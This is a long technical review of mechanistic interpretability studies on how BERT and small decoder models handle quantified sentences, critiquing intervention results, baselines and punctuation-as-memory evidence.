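| Phrase | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | bread | bread | equivalence |
| Predicate | eats no bread | eats no bread | equivalence |
| Subject noun phrase | baker | angry baker | reverse entailment |
| Sentence | every baker eats no bread | no angry baker eats no bread | alternation |

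The last row is labeled "contradiction" because the premise also covers angry bakers. Under the dataset's assumption that no phrase is empty, angry bakers exist, and the premise implies that they eat no bread, so the hypothesis is false.

Now suppose an intervention changes only the relation between the object noun phrases. If the override has "stale bread" in its premise and "bread" in its hypothesis, the relation becomes entailment. The algorithm then answers as if the base compared "Every baker eats no stale bread" with "No angry baker eats no bread". The first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second, since angry bakers might eat fresh bread or no bread at all, so the answer changes to neutral. If the override has "bread" in its premise and "stale bread" in its hypothesis, the answer remains "contradiction", so the swap wouldn't test whether the network uses the relation.

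The override could just as well contain "odd idea" and "idea", since only the relation should carry over. MQNLI therefore tests abstract relations, which is more demanding than testing whether "nice" can be replaced with "great".

### How much of the tree BERT matched

The 2019 paper trained networks on 500,000 examples chosen so that each step of the algorithm occurs with every possible input, but no more than necessary. Standard networks of the time classified at most about 54% of new examples correctly. Two networks with the tree built into their architecture reached 80.2% and 90.3%.

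In 2021 Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on the same task and got 88.5% on the test set. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word in both directions, got 46.3%, although it had learned 99.4% of the training examples. BERT without its usual pretraining on ordinary text got about 49%.

Interventions could then test whether BERT succeeded by using something like the tree. The researchers tested each of the tree's 14 intermediate variables at 11 layers, leaving out the last layer because only the opening marker can affect the answer there. For each variable they tried a few token positions, usually those of the words in the phrase plus the marker tokens. They used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs for each place tested.

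As with MoNLI, the main measure is the size of the largest subset of examples in which every pair matches the algorithm in both directions. The next table gives this size as a share of the 1,000 examples, at the best place for each variable.

| Relation between aligned phrases | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Object quantifiers | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Subject adjectives | 6.7% | 2.5% |
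| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Object nouns | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Adverbs | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Verbs with adverbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Predicates, including any negation | 11.8% | 0.9% |

For 383 examples, BERT behaved as if it stored the relation between the premise's and hypothesis's object noun phrases at layer 4, in the position of the premise's object adjective. The paper's discussion doesn't name a layer for any other variable. The relation between the subject noun phrases has the same form, but its largest subset of examples is less than a fifth of the size, so BERT doesn't seem to process subjects and objects in the same way.

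The evidence is much weaker for quantifiers and whole predicates, which matter most here. The quantifier relations reach 13.1% and 7.3%, and the relation between whole predicates, such as "eats no bread" in the example, reaches 11.8%. The table has no row for the verb phrase with its quantified object but without negation, which the supplement shows only as heatmaps. The search covered only the negation tokens and the markers for the predicate with negation, and only the object quantifiers and the markers for the phrase without it. If BERT collects the predicate at the verb, this search would have missed it.

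Even the 38.3% needs careful interpretation, because many of the pairs among the 383 examples may be ones that a replacement with no effect would also pass. The success rates in the heatmaps cover only pairs whose answer should change, but a subset in the table needs to contain only one such pair. In MoNLI, one such pair guarantees that every example in the subset has a partner with which the answer must change. This isn't true of MQNLI, where the same new relation can change the answer for one base but not for another, as with "stale bread".

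The BiLSTM's tiny subsets show that the criterion isn't trivial to meet. But the BiLSTM also failed the task, so the comparison can't show whether a network could do well on MQNLI without the tree.

The researchers also tested variants of the hypothesis in which the stored variable depends on slightly different words. The largest subset shrinks from 38.3% to 8.8% if the variable depends only on the object nouns, and to 14.1% if it depends only on the adjectives. The vector therefore appears to combine adjectives and nouns, which is good evidence for composition. Adding the premise's subject noun gives 37.2%, and adding the premise's verb gives 35.6%. Both are below the original 38.3%, but the differences are too small to rule out that the vector also carries information about the rest of the sentence.

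### Probes on the same relations

The same paper trained linear probes to predict each relation from BERT's vectors. For the object noun phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every place tested, but interventions had the expected effect at only a few. BERT's vectors thus carry the relation in many places where changing them does not have the effect the tree predicts.

To check whether a probe was just memorising words, the researchers also trained it on random labels and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. This difference, called selectivity, supported the same conclusions as plain accuracy for noun phrases. It was close to zero for quantifiers, because there are only 16 combinations of two quantifiers and a probe can easily memorise a random label for each. The probes therefore provide little evidence about whether BERT represents the relation between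 "every" and "no" or just the two words.

On MoNLI, probes and interventions also pointed to different locations. Probes could recover the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 locations, all except the opening marker in layers 1 and 2. At the same marker in layers 3 and 4, they could recover the relation but not the final answer, which suggested that BERT might store the relation there before using it. Interventions on a sample of pairs instead favoured the hypothesis's noun. They don't rule out the marker, since the researchers ran the full set of pairs at only one location.

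### Training a network to follow the tree

The next step was to train a network to have the desired structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT). During training, the method swaps vectors between a base and an override run and uses the algorithm's answer after the matching swap as the correct label:

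loss = Σ CE(algorithm's answer after the swap, network's answer after the swap)

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient flows back through both runs, so training changes both how earlier layers produce the vector and how later layers use it.

Another two-neuron network for "a and b" illustrates why correct answers aren't enough:

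- h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
- h₂ = 0.05a + 0.50b

The output is True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores a and h₂ stores b. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the override, copying h₁ from the override into the base should give "1 and 1", which is True. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the output stays False.

Over all 32 possible swaps, the network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%, compared with 75% for a replacement that has no effect. Only half of the answers that should change do. One training update brings the IIA to 100% without changing any of the ordinary answers.

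For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues chose the relation between the two verb phrases, including their quantified objects but not any negation, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread". They assigned this relation to the verb of the premise and trained separate models with it at layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Task accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% from layer 6 onwards. Accuracy was lower when the relation was placed in the first few layers, probably because attention had not yet brought enough information about the other words to the verb.

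Data augmentation created extra training examples by swapping the same phrases in the text instead of the vectors inside the network. It also led to near-perfect answers, but IIA was very low. Two versions of BERT can thus be equally good at quantified inference while only one represents the predicate relation at the hypothesized location. The other may represent it at a different token or not compute it as a separate step, and a test at one fixed location can't distinguish these possibilities.

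IIT shows that BERT can represent the relation between two quantified predicates in a single vector from the middle layers onward, but it is not evidence that models do this without being trained to.

### From BERT to decoders

The best location in the 2021 study, layer 4 at the premise's adjective, could not work in a decoder. It appears to hold a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, but a decoder would process the adjective before reading any of the hypothesis. The premise's verb in the IIT experiment has the same problem. The MoNLI location is possible in a decoder because the hypothesis's noun comes after the premise. A decoder could represent "eats no bread" at its own tokens, but it could compute the relation to a later phrase only at or after that later phrase.

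Another limitation is that the BERT model for MQNLI was trained on labels for 11 smaller pairs of phrases per example, as well as labels for whole sentences. The phrase labels included the relations that the researchers later looked for with interventions. Without them, the model's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The partial match with the tree therefore comes partly from how the model was trained, and a model trained only to predict text might handle quantifiers quite differently.

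The researchers also matched BERT to the algorithm one variable at a time, reducing the tree in each test to its inputs, its output and a single relation in between. Even together, these results can't establish that BERT builds the predicate relation from the object relation and then combines it with the subject, as the algorithm does. Like other interchange results, they also don't show whether later layers read a stored relation repeatedly.

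Later work still uses interchange interventions and derives the expected answer from an explicit hypothesis. *Bucketing the Good Apples* also keeps the requirement that a swap work in both directions. Later work has mostly replaced the search for matching subsets with IIA, which the IIT paper defines over all pairs. IIA is easier to compute and to compare across layers, but it drops the condition that at least some answers must change, so the score again includes baseline agreement.

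Instead of choosing among whole vectors, distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for directions inside them. The subspace it found for relations like "dog entails mammal" split into the identities of the two words, which adds to the doubt about what the layer 3 vector in MoNLI held. Chauhan and colleagues returned to whole vectors in their tests on decoders, but did not use a tree of relations between two sentences.

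## Replacing the predicate at each layer

The most direct evidence on where decoders use a quantified predicate comes from Chauhan and colleagues. In rules such as "All blue things are nice", they replaced the activation of one word at each layer of three small models and measured how often the models gave the expected answer. In rules with "if", the replacement stopped working after the early or middle layers. In rules with "all", it seemed to keep working in every layer for about 40% of prompts, but a replacement that does nothing could also score 40%.

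The study began in early 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a programme for research teams. Chauhan and Geiger (2024) had already found, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, that GPT-2 collects crucial information about rules and sentences at full stops. The team wanted to know whether models form such summaries early and reuse them, or stay sensitive to the separate parts of a sentence in later layers. They expected models to collect information in early layers and apply rules in later ones.

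### Three small models

OpenAI's GPT-2 small is the smallest of the three models. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B specialises in code, and Gemma 2B is a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Each had to answer every question with True, False or Unknown.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 27% | 44% | 45% |
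| Accuracy with examples in the prompt | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |

None of the models could do the task at first. GPT-2 did worse than random guessing among the three answers, which would give about 33% accuracy. Examples in the prompt hardly helped, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on RuleTaker, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They updated all of GPT-2's weights. For the two larger models, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them.

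The results therefore apply to models that had just learned the task from artificial examples. A model that learned to handle "all" from ordinary text might work differently.

### The prompts

Each test item has a base prompt, an override prompt, a question, and the answers before and after a successful replacement. The model reads the base prompt and then the question. The paper illustrates the two kinds of rule with these examples:

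| | Conditional rule | Universal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Dave is nice. If Dave is nice then he is happy. | All blue things are nice. |
| Override prompt | Ram is cool. If Ram is cool then he is great. | All green things are great. |
| Replacement | "happy" gets the activation of "great" | "nice" gets the activation of "great" |
| Question | Is Dave great? | Are all blue things great? |
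| Right answer without the replacement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Right answer if only the new property carries over | True | True |

The researchers replaced the whole output of each layer in turn at that one token. Replacing the whole output captures the combined effect of attention and the MLP.

These examples test for the new property. Another item tests whether the old property is gone. Its base prompt is "Rabbit like squirrel. If something like squirrel then squirrel chase rabbit", and its override prompt is "Anne is young. If someone is quiet then they are young". The answer to "Squirrel chase rabbit?" is True before the replacement and should be Unknown after it.

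This item also shows a practical difficulty, since no single word in "squirrel chase rabbit" corresponds to "young". If only "rabbit" changes, the rule ends in something like "then squirrel chase young", which makes no sense. Chauhan and colleagues don't explain how they matched tokens in such cases.

### The results for "if" and "all"

With conditional rules, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in GPT-2 starts at about 50%, falls to about 5% by layer 6, and stays low. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 processes the consequent in the early layers. After that, changing the consequent's own token has little effect, because earlier activations have already determined which consequent the model uses. The other two models show a similar pattern with lower IIA.

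| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" rules, IIA in the first layer | about 50% | about 30% | about 25% |
| "If" rules, where IIA drops | by layer 6 | around layer 4 | around layer 7 |
| "All" rules, lowest IIA | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| "All" rules, shape of the curve | falls with depth | constant | constant |

With universal rules, IIA never falls below about 40% in any model. It is still higher in GPT-2's early layers than in its late ones, but it is constant across layers in DeepSeek and Gemma.

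The researchers also replaced adjectives and subjects, and plotted the resulting curves in the appendix without stating values. In GPT-2, both curves start high and end low. Neither curve drops as far as the one for conditionals in any model, and neither is constant in both DeepSeek and Gemma. The paper gives no example pairs for these two tests, so the expected answers are unclear. But the comparison suggests that a fairly high IIA in the late layers is not peculiar to "all" rules, since only the conditional test falls to a very low level.

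### "Maintained or re-applied"

In 40% of cases, replacing the predicate at any layer makes the model answer as though the prompt contained the new one. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the model never stops processing the predicate. They interpret the constant curves as the model "revisiting the universal quantification in equal measure in every layer". They suggest that predicates are "repeatedly maintained or re-applied", and that a model commits to a conditional's consequent early and doesn't return to it.

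The phrase "maintained or re-applied" leaves open whether the model keeps the predicate or recomputes it. The researchers call their interpretations speculative because the experiments do not directly identify mechanisms.

A more basic problem is that the replacement may not have caused the 40%. Chauhan and colleagues don't report the baseline agreement, but for GPT-2 one can infer it from the curves.

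### GPT-2's last layer

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, and the plots cover all of them. If the researchers took GPT-2's answer from the last token, as is usual, the IIA at layer 11 must equal the baseline agreement, because a replacement there comes too late to affect the answer.

In the "all" test, GPT-2's curve never falls below about 40%, so its last point is at least that high. The model's unaltered answer therefore matches the expected answer in at least about 40% of the pairs. In the "if" test, the last point is about 5%, so the two answers match in about 5% of the pairs.

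At the last layer, neither replacement can have any effect, so the difference between "all" and "if" comes entirely from the test pairs. GPT-2 may treat the two kinds of rule in exactly the same way there. The same is probably true of the layers just before it, where the curves are already near their last-layer levels.

Chauhan and colleagues do not report this inference, but it doesn't assume anything about how GPT-2 reasons, and it fits other results in their paper. When they replaced the activation at the first full stop in DeepSeek, IIA was about 20% in most layers, with one peak. Different tests therefore seem to have different floors, as expected if the floor depends on the pairs.

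A floor of 40% is not unusual for a task with three answers. Suppose the model's unaltered answer and the expected answer were independent. They would match a third of the time if each answer were equally common, and in 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.20² ≈ 40% of pairs if the three answers made up 55%, 25% and 20% of cases.

### What remains of GPT-2's curve

Only the part of GPT-2's "all" curve above the 40% floor can reflect an effect of the replacement. The paper doesn't give the curve's starting value. If it were 60%, for example, the replacement would have produced the expected answer in (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or a third, of the pairs whose answer should change. This share would fall towards zero with depth.

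The same correction hardly changes the "if" curve. For "if", the replacement works in about 47% of the changeable pairs at the first layer, or (50 − 5)/(100 − 5), and in almost none from layer 6 onwards.

After the correction, both curves in GPT-2 fall with depth, though possibly at different rates. A slower decline for "all" could mean that GPT-2 uses the predicate of an "all" rule in more layers than it uses the consequent of an "if" rule, but it would not show equal use in every layer up to the last.

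Another experiment in the same paper makes it less likely that GPT-2 uses the predicate in the rule in its late layers. GPT-2 still answers accurately when the researchers set every activation except the one at the question mark to zero in any one of the last five layers. If the question mark's activation holds enough information to answer by then, the predicate in the rule does not have to be used again.

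### The flat curves in DeepSeek and Gemma

The curve should fall steadily if the model reads the predicate equally in every layer, or stay high and then drop if the model reads it only once, in a late layer. A constant 40% fits neither pattern.

The baseline for DeepSeek and Gemma is probably also around 40%. If all three models were tested on the same pairs, the expected answers were the same. All three get at least 93% of ordinary RuleTaker questions right, so their unaltered answers should mostly agree too, unless the test questions were much harder for some of them. With a baseline near 40%, DeepSeek and Gemma would score about as well with the replacement as without it.

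The flat curves would then mean that replacing the predicate had no net effect even in the first layer, where it should work best. Claiming that the model uses the predicate in every layer requires a visible effect somewhere, and this curve may not show one.

With "if" rules, IIA started at 30% in DeepSeek and 25% in Gemma and then dropped, so the replacements must have changed some answers. A general programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the flat curves, and the cause is more likely specific to the "all" test.

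The form of the question might explain the flat curve. According to Clark and colleagues, RuleTaker's questions are only about individuals, as in "Bob is green". If the test used questions like "Are all blue things great?", the models were never fine-tuned on that kind of question. A model might give the same answer to every unfamiliar question, regardless of the rule. If it always answered Unknown, and Unknown were the expected answer in 40% of the pairs, its curve would be flat at 40%.

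This would also explain how models with over 90% accuracy on RuleTaker could ignore the predicate here. An easy check would be to edit "nice" to "great" in the text itself. If the answer to "Are all blue things great?" did not change to True, no replacement inside the model could be expected to make it True. Chauhan and colleagues don't report such a check.

### When a working replacement leaves IIA flat

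A flat curve could also come from the scoring, even if the replacement works perfectly in the early layers. Suppose Chauhan and colleagues applied their definition of the expected answer literally and derived it from "All green things are great". The expected answer about blue things is then always Unknown:

| Question | Answer without the replacement | Answer after a working replacement | Expected answer |
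|---|---|---|---|
| Are all blue things nice? | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| Are all blue things great? | Unknown | True | Unknown |

By this standard, the model gets only the second question right if the replacement has no effect, and only the first if it fully works. If the test contains equally many questions of each kind, IIA is 50% in both cases. It is also 50% when the replacement works only some of the time, as long as it works equally often for both kinds.

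The curve would then be flat even though the replacement changed every answer in the first layer and none in the last. The level could be 40% instead of 50% if 40% of the questions were about the new property and 60% about the old one. The curve would then stay flat only if the replacement worked less often on questions about the old property.

The researchers may not have scored the answers this way. They describe the 40% result as the model answering as if the prompt contained the new predicate, which suggests that they expected True for the second question. But the dataset's label for the expected answer is "override answer", which fits the literal version.

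Counting the answers that change at each layer, in any direction, would distinguish these cases. If almost none change, the replacement has no effect. If many change in the early layers and few in the late ones, the models use the predicate early and IIA does not show it.

### Why the "if" curves start so low

The conditional results are easier to interpret, but they also contain a discrepancy. A replacement in the first layer should succeed about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly, which is 93% to 96% of the time. The actual first-layer success rates are 50%, 30% and 25%.

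Several things could have caused this:

- The real prompts contain distractor sentences, which the published examples leave out. Another fact or rule may support the old answer.
- Some consequents do not line up word for word, as with "squirrel chase rabbit" and "young".
- A tokenizer may split a word into several pieces. Replacing one piece would leave part of the old word in place.
- The expected answers may not match what the edited rule implies.

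GPT-2 has a further disadvantage because it adds position information to each token's vector at the start, whereas DeepSeek and Gemma apply position inside attention. In GPT-2, an activation from another prompt can therefore carry the wrong position. This disadvantage is unlikely to be the main cause, since GPT-2 has the highest starting value.

A low starting value means that the curves describe only the pairs for which the replacement worked, which are at most half of all pairs. These pairs may be easier than the rest. For example, if they have fewer distractors, the model might finish with the consequent at an earlier layer than usual.

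The successful cases needn't involve reasoning either. *Thinking Aloud* (2021) tested GPT-2, without fine-tuning, on chains of rules and found that it mostly chose the answer whose predicate occurred most often in the rules' "then" parts. Replacing all the "if" parts with unrelated or nonsensical statements did not affect its performance. A model that chooses answers this way would also answer that Dave is great once "great" replaces "happy", because "great" now appears in a "then" part.

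Fine-tuned GPT-2 can hardly rely on matching predicates alone, given its 96% accuracy. The intervention could easily test for this with a rule that begins "If Dave is tall" and a prompt that doesn't say whether Dave is tall. A successful replacement should then leave the answer at Unknown, while a model that only matched predicates would still answer True.

### Two tests that differ in more than the rule

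Even with a fair baseline, the comparison between "if" and "all" would be hard to interpret. The conditional example includes a fact about Dave, which the model has to combine with the rule. The universal example has no such fact, and its question repeats the rule almost word for word, so a model could answer it by comparing the question with the rule, without applying the rule to anyone.

The rules also differ, since one is about Dave and the other about all blue things. A closer comparison would keep the fact and the question about Dave the same and change only the rule's wording, from "All blue things are nice" to "If something is blue then it is nice", which means the same thing. Such wordings are chosen at random in RuleTaker, so these pairs would be easy to construct. If the curves still differed, the wording would have to be the cause.

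The experiment also uses "all" at the start of both the base and override prompts and never replaces it with "some". The results therefore cannot show whether the model represents the fact that the predicate applies to every member of the class, or only the predicate itself. RuleTaker cannot be used to test this either, because it contains no existential statements.

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that, because they replaced only one part of each sentence, their results may reflect how the models process syntax in general rather than how they reason. They suggest replacing whole rules in future work, for example exchanging "if … then" for "if and only if … then". One could also replace the predicate in a plain fact, turning "Dave is nice" into "Dave is great", and ask "Is Dave great?", which can be answered without a rule. If the curve looked the same as for a rule, there would be little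 reason to attribute it to reasoning.

The paper does not report how many pairs each test used. With 100 pairs, an IIA of 40% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a curve that looks constant could have a modest slope.

### Model names and layer counts

The paper describes its models inconsistently, and for two of them this affects how to read the end of the curve. It gives DeepSeek 24 layers in one place and 22 in another, and the plots seem to end at layer 21. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B has 24 layers. If the numbering starts at 0, the plots leave out the last two layers, which could still use the predicate, so the last plotted value may not equal the baseline agreement.

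The uncertainty is larger for Gemma. The appendix names the model as Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers, but the plots seem to end at layer 17. That would be the last layer of the original Gemma 2B, which has 18. If the model was Gemma-2, eight layers are missing from the plots.

Real late use of the predicate therefore remains possible. If either model read the predicate only in the missing layers, its curve would be flat up to the last plotted point. Even then, the model would be reading the predicate once or a few times in late layers, not using it repeatedly in every layer. This would also be surprising in DeepSeek, which seems to finish with the consequent of an "if" rule by layer 4. GPT-2 has no missing layers, yet its curve still has a floor of about 40%, which suggests that the test pairs alone produce this level.

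The descriptions of GPT-2 have errors too. The appendix describes it as a version fine-tuned to write patent claims, while the main text says that the researchers began with "vanilla" models. The appendix also says that GPT-2 normalises its vectors after each part of a layer, but it does so before each part. Neither point matters much for the curves, particularly since the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights, but anyone repeating the study would need to know which models to download.

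### The preprint and the published version

The team posted the preprint *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* in August 2025, and the final paper appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Both versions contain the same figures for both kinds of rule and the same interpretation of the constant curves as equal use in every layer.

The final version adds the accuracies before fine-tuning, which show that the models could not do the task without it. It also adds the phrase "maintained or re-applied" and the statement that the interpretations are speculative. The preprint listed the different responses to "if" and "all" among its main findings. The final version drops this from the list but keeps it in the abstract, without the caveat.

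Neither the preprint nor the final version reports how often the answer is the same before and after a successful replacement, so it is unclear from the paper whether 40% is the baseline. Only the preprint links to the project's code. There seems to be no published replication or reply.

Every test item contains both answers, so the missing number should be easy to get by counting the items in which they are the same. Rerunning the interventions would also take little computing time, since Chauhan and colleagues needed only about 25 hours on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, for all their experiments.

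## Erasing tokens and exchanging whole layers

Replacing the vector at "nice" can show when a model stops using that token, but not where the information went. Coarser interventions can help locate it. Researchers have erased the vectors of chosen tokens, such as full stops, to see whether a model can still answer, and have skipped, repeated or reordered whole layers. The results suggest that fine-tuned GPT-2 gathers the content of sentences at punctuation marks before it answers. None of these experiments tested whether information about a quantified predicate also moves there.

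### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers test whether a token is necessary at some layer by setting its vector to zero after that layer, leaving the other tokens unchanged and running the remaining layers. If accuracy collapses, the token was necessary. They test whether a token is sufficient by setting all the other vectors to zero instead. If the model still answers correctly, the remaining token held enough information.

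The prompt "All blue things are nice. Dave is blue. Is Dave nice?" has three punctuation tokens and eleven words. Erasing each group in turn has four possible outcomes:

| Punctuation erased | Words erased | Where the needed information is |
|---|---|---|
| inaccurate | accurate | only at the punctuation |
| accurate | accurate | a full copy in each group |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | divided between the groups |
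| accurate | inaccurate | only at the words |

The last column assumes that erasing a vector removes information and does no other damage.

The model computes its answer from the final vector of the last token, which is the question mark. The question mark is therefore certain to be both necessary and sufficient after the last layer, whether or not the model uses punctuation to summarise sentences.

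### Punctuation in three small models

To follow up Chauhan and Geiger's finding that fine-tuned GPT-2 collects information at full stops, Chauhan and colleagues ran both erasure tests on their three models, treating full stops and question marks as one group:

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers where punctuation is sufficient | 7 to 11 | first and last | 12, 15 and 17 |
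| Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 (the first) | none |

Layer 11 is GPT-2's last, so its result was certain, but the results for layers 7 to 10 are informative. In those layers, the punctuation tokens are sufficient and the word tokens alone are not. In three of Gemma's layers, the punctuation tokens are sufficient but not necessary, which suggests that both the punctuation and the words contain the information.

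For GPT-2, the researchers also tested full stops and the question mark separately. Full stops are necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. The question mark is both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. Full stops are also sufficient in layer 7, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from them to the question mark there.

The researchers erased layer outputs, so full stops left intact after layer 7 can affect the answer only through attention in layers 8 to 11. The question mark already has enough information after layer 7, but if it is erased there, it can still get the information from the full stops. This fits a transfer around layer 7 that leaves a usable copy at the full stops.

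Some results are hard to explain by where information is located. The question mark is sufficient after layer 4 but not after layers 5 or 6, even though information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it. Similarly, DeepSeek's punctuation is sufficient after the first layer and the last, but not after any layer in between.

Another puzzle is that, at layer 4, GPT-2 answers accurately from the question mark alone but not when only the full stops are erased, even though the question mark and all the words are then intact. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they erased the full stops, kept the question mark, and varied the share of other tokens they kept: one in 15, one in 5, one in 2 or four in 5. Accuracy fell as they kept more. This confirms that the extra tokens reduce accuracy, but doesn't explain why they do so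 only when the full stops are gone.

### From a sentence to its full stop

Erasing full stops shows that they matter, but doesn't show what information they hold. To find out, Chauhan and colleagues used interchange interventions. In one example, the base prompt begins "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey." and the override prompt begins "Ben is purple. Adam is cool." They replaced the vector at the first full stop in the base prompt with the one from the override prompt, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers True, the replacement vector contained the fact about Ben. In a separate test, they replaced all the words of the first sentence but not its full stop.

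In DeepSeek, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at the full stop jumps from its usual 20% to about 60% at layer 4. If 20% is the baseline agreement, the replacement worked in about half, (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), of the pairs whose answer should change. GPT-2's IIA curve also peaks at layer 4, but less abruptly.

The curve for the sentence's words starts high in all three models and then falls steeply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, it falls at the layer where the curve for the full stop peaks, as one would expect if the sentence's content had moved to the full stop. In Gemma, replacing the full stop has almost no effect, so the information must move by another route.

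In DeepSeek, a replacement at the full stop works after layer 4 but not after the layers around it. This narrow peak suggests that the full stop holds the sentence's content only briefly. Taken at face value, the result means that the content reaches the full stop in layer 4 and moves to other tokens in layer 5, and that later layers don't keep using the full stop.

Chauhan and colleagues had expected a clearer pattern, either a steadily high IIA at the full stop or a gradual change across the first four layers in the erasure test. They take GPT-2's dependence on its full stops in layers 0 to 4 as support for a transfer. But GPT-2 already depends on them after layer 0, when they can hold little information about the sentence and every word is still intact. Later heads could copy that information again, unless they depend on the full stop's own vector to detect where the sentence ends. Setting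 a vector to zero removes both its content and its identity as a full stop, while replacing it with the average full stop vector would remove mainly the content.

The evidence that information moves thus concerns whole sentences, and the published examples of these sentences are plain facts about individuals. It doesn't extend to quantified predicates, for several reasons:

- All the words changed together, so the test can't show what happened to "nice" by itself.
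- The paper reports no replacement of the full stop after a rule with "all".
- The predicate curves for "all" are flat in DeepSeek and Gemma, so there is no drop to compare with a peak at a full stop.

The evidence is slightly stronger for "if". DeepSeek's curve for the consequent drops around layer 4, where its curve for the first full stop peaks, but the two curves come from different sentences.

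An easy direct test would be to replace the full stop's vector in "All blue things are nice" with the one from "All blue things are great", and separately to replace the vector for "nice" while keeping the full stop's original vector. If only the full stop replacement has an effect after layer 4, the predicate has moved to the full stop.

### Other evidence of punctuation as memory

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) made almost this comparison for sentiment. Their prompts describe two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and end with a line such as "John feels very". Pythia-2.8B should continue with a word like "excited" or "nervous". They swapped loving and hating inside the model and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the two words' scores. They froze the attention weights so that attention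 could not shift away from the altered tokens.

| Altered tokens | Change in the score gap |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Words only, with the comma unchanged | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma matters about as much as all the words before it. But the information has not moved under the strict definition, because the model still depends on those words.

The effect of the full stop, relative to that of the phrase, grew with distance. When the researchers put irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio of the two effects rose from 0.29 with no extra tokens to 1.15 with 22. RuleTaker prompts can contain many facts and rules, so the distance between a rule and the question may affect how much a model relies on the rule's full stop. A test on bare two-sentence prompts could miss this.

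The pattern also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the direction that represents sentiment. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas.

The vector at a punctuation mark can hold more than a single attribute. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. They tested seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The decoders reproduced simple sentences like "The captain helped the baker" perfectly from every layer tested. Among sentences with more varied structure, they usually reproduced more than half word for word.

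These decoders are a kind of probe, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether the models use the decoded information. Replacing the full stop has almost no effect in the small Gemma, although a full stop may contain the sentence in a different Gemma model.

McCoy and colleagues also studied how the full stop encodes the sentence. A formula that records each word with its position, counted from both ends, matched the full stop's vectors much better than one that records grammatical roles. A full stop after "All blue things are nice" might therefore store the words in order without yet linking "blue" to "nice". A later layer that reads this stored copy would still have to compute the link.

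*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that minor tokens such as commas and articles carry a surprising amount of context. Deleting them, even only the irrelevant ones, lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on a test of reasoning over long texts. This is weaker evidence about what the model stores in these tokens, since text without commas and articles is also unusual and harder to read.

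### Why the three models might differ

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 relies on punctuation because it can process only short texts. They say GPT-2 has the smallest context window (the longest text a model can handle), followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma. But their appendix lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. By those figures, DeepSeek has the largest window, yet it relies on full stops more than Gemma does. They also suggest that Gemma differs because it learned partly by imitating a larger model.

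The fine-tuning method may be a better explanation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 fully but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the other two models. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same models in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes to work out family relations from short stories. In one story, Michael has a son called John, who has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter.

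Full fine-tuning and LoRA both led models to combine relations at intermediate tokens, before reaching the question, but full fine-tuning made them send more information through these tokens. The tokens were mostly later family words, not punctuation. Still, fine-tuning all three of Chauhan and colleagues' models in the same way would be a sensible first check before attributing the differences to the models themselves.

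### Unnatural states and self-repair

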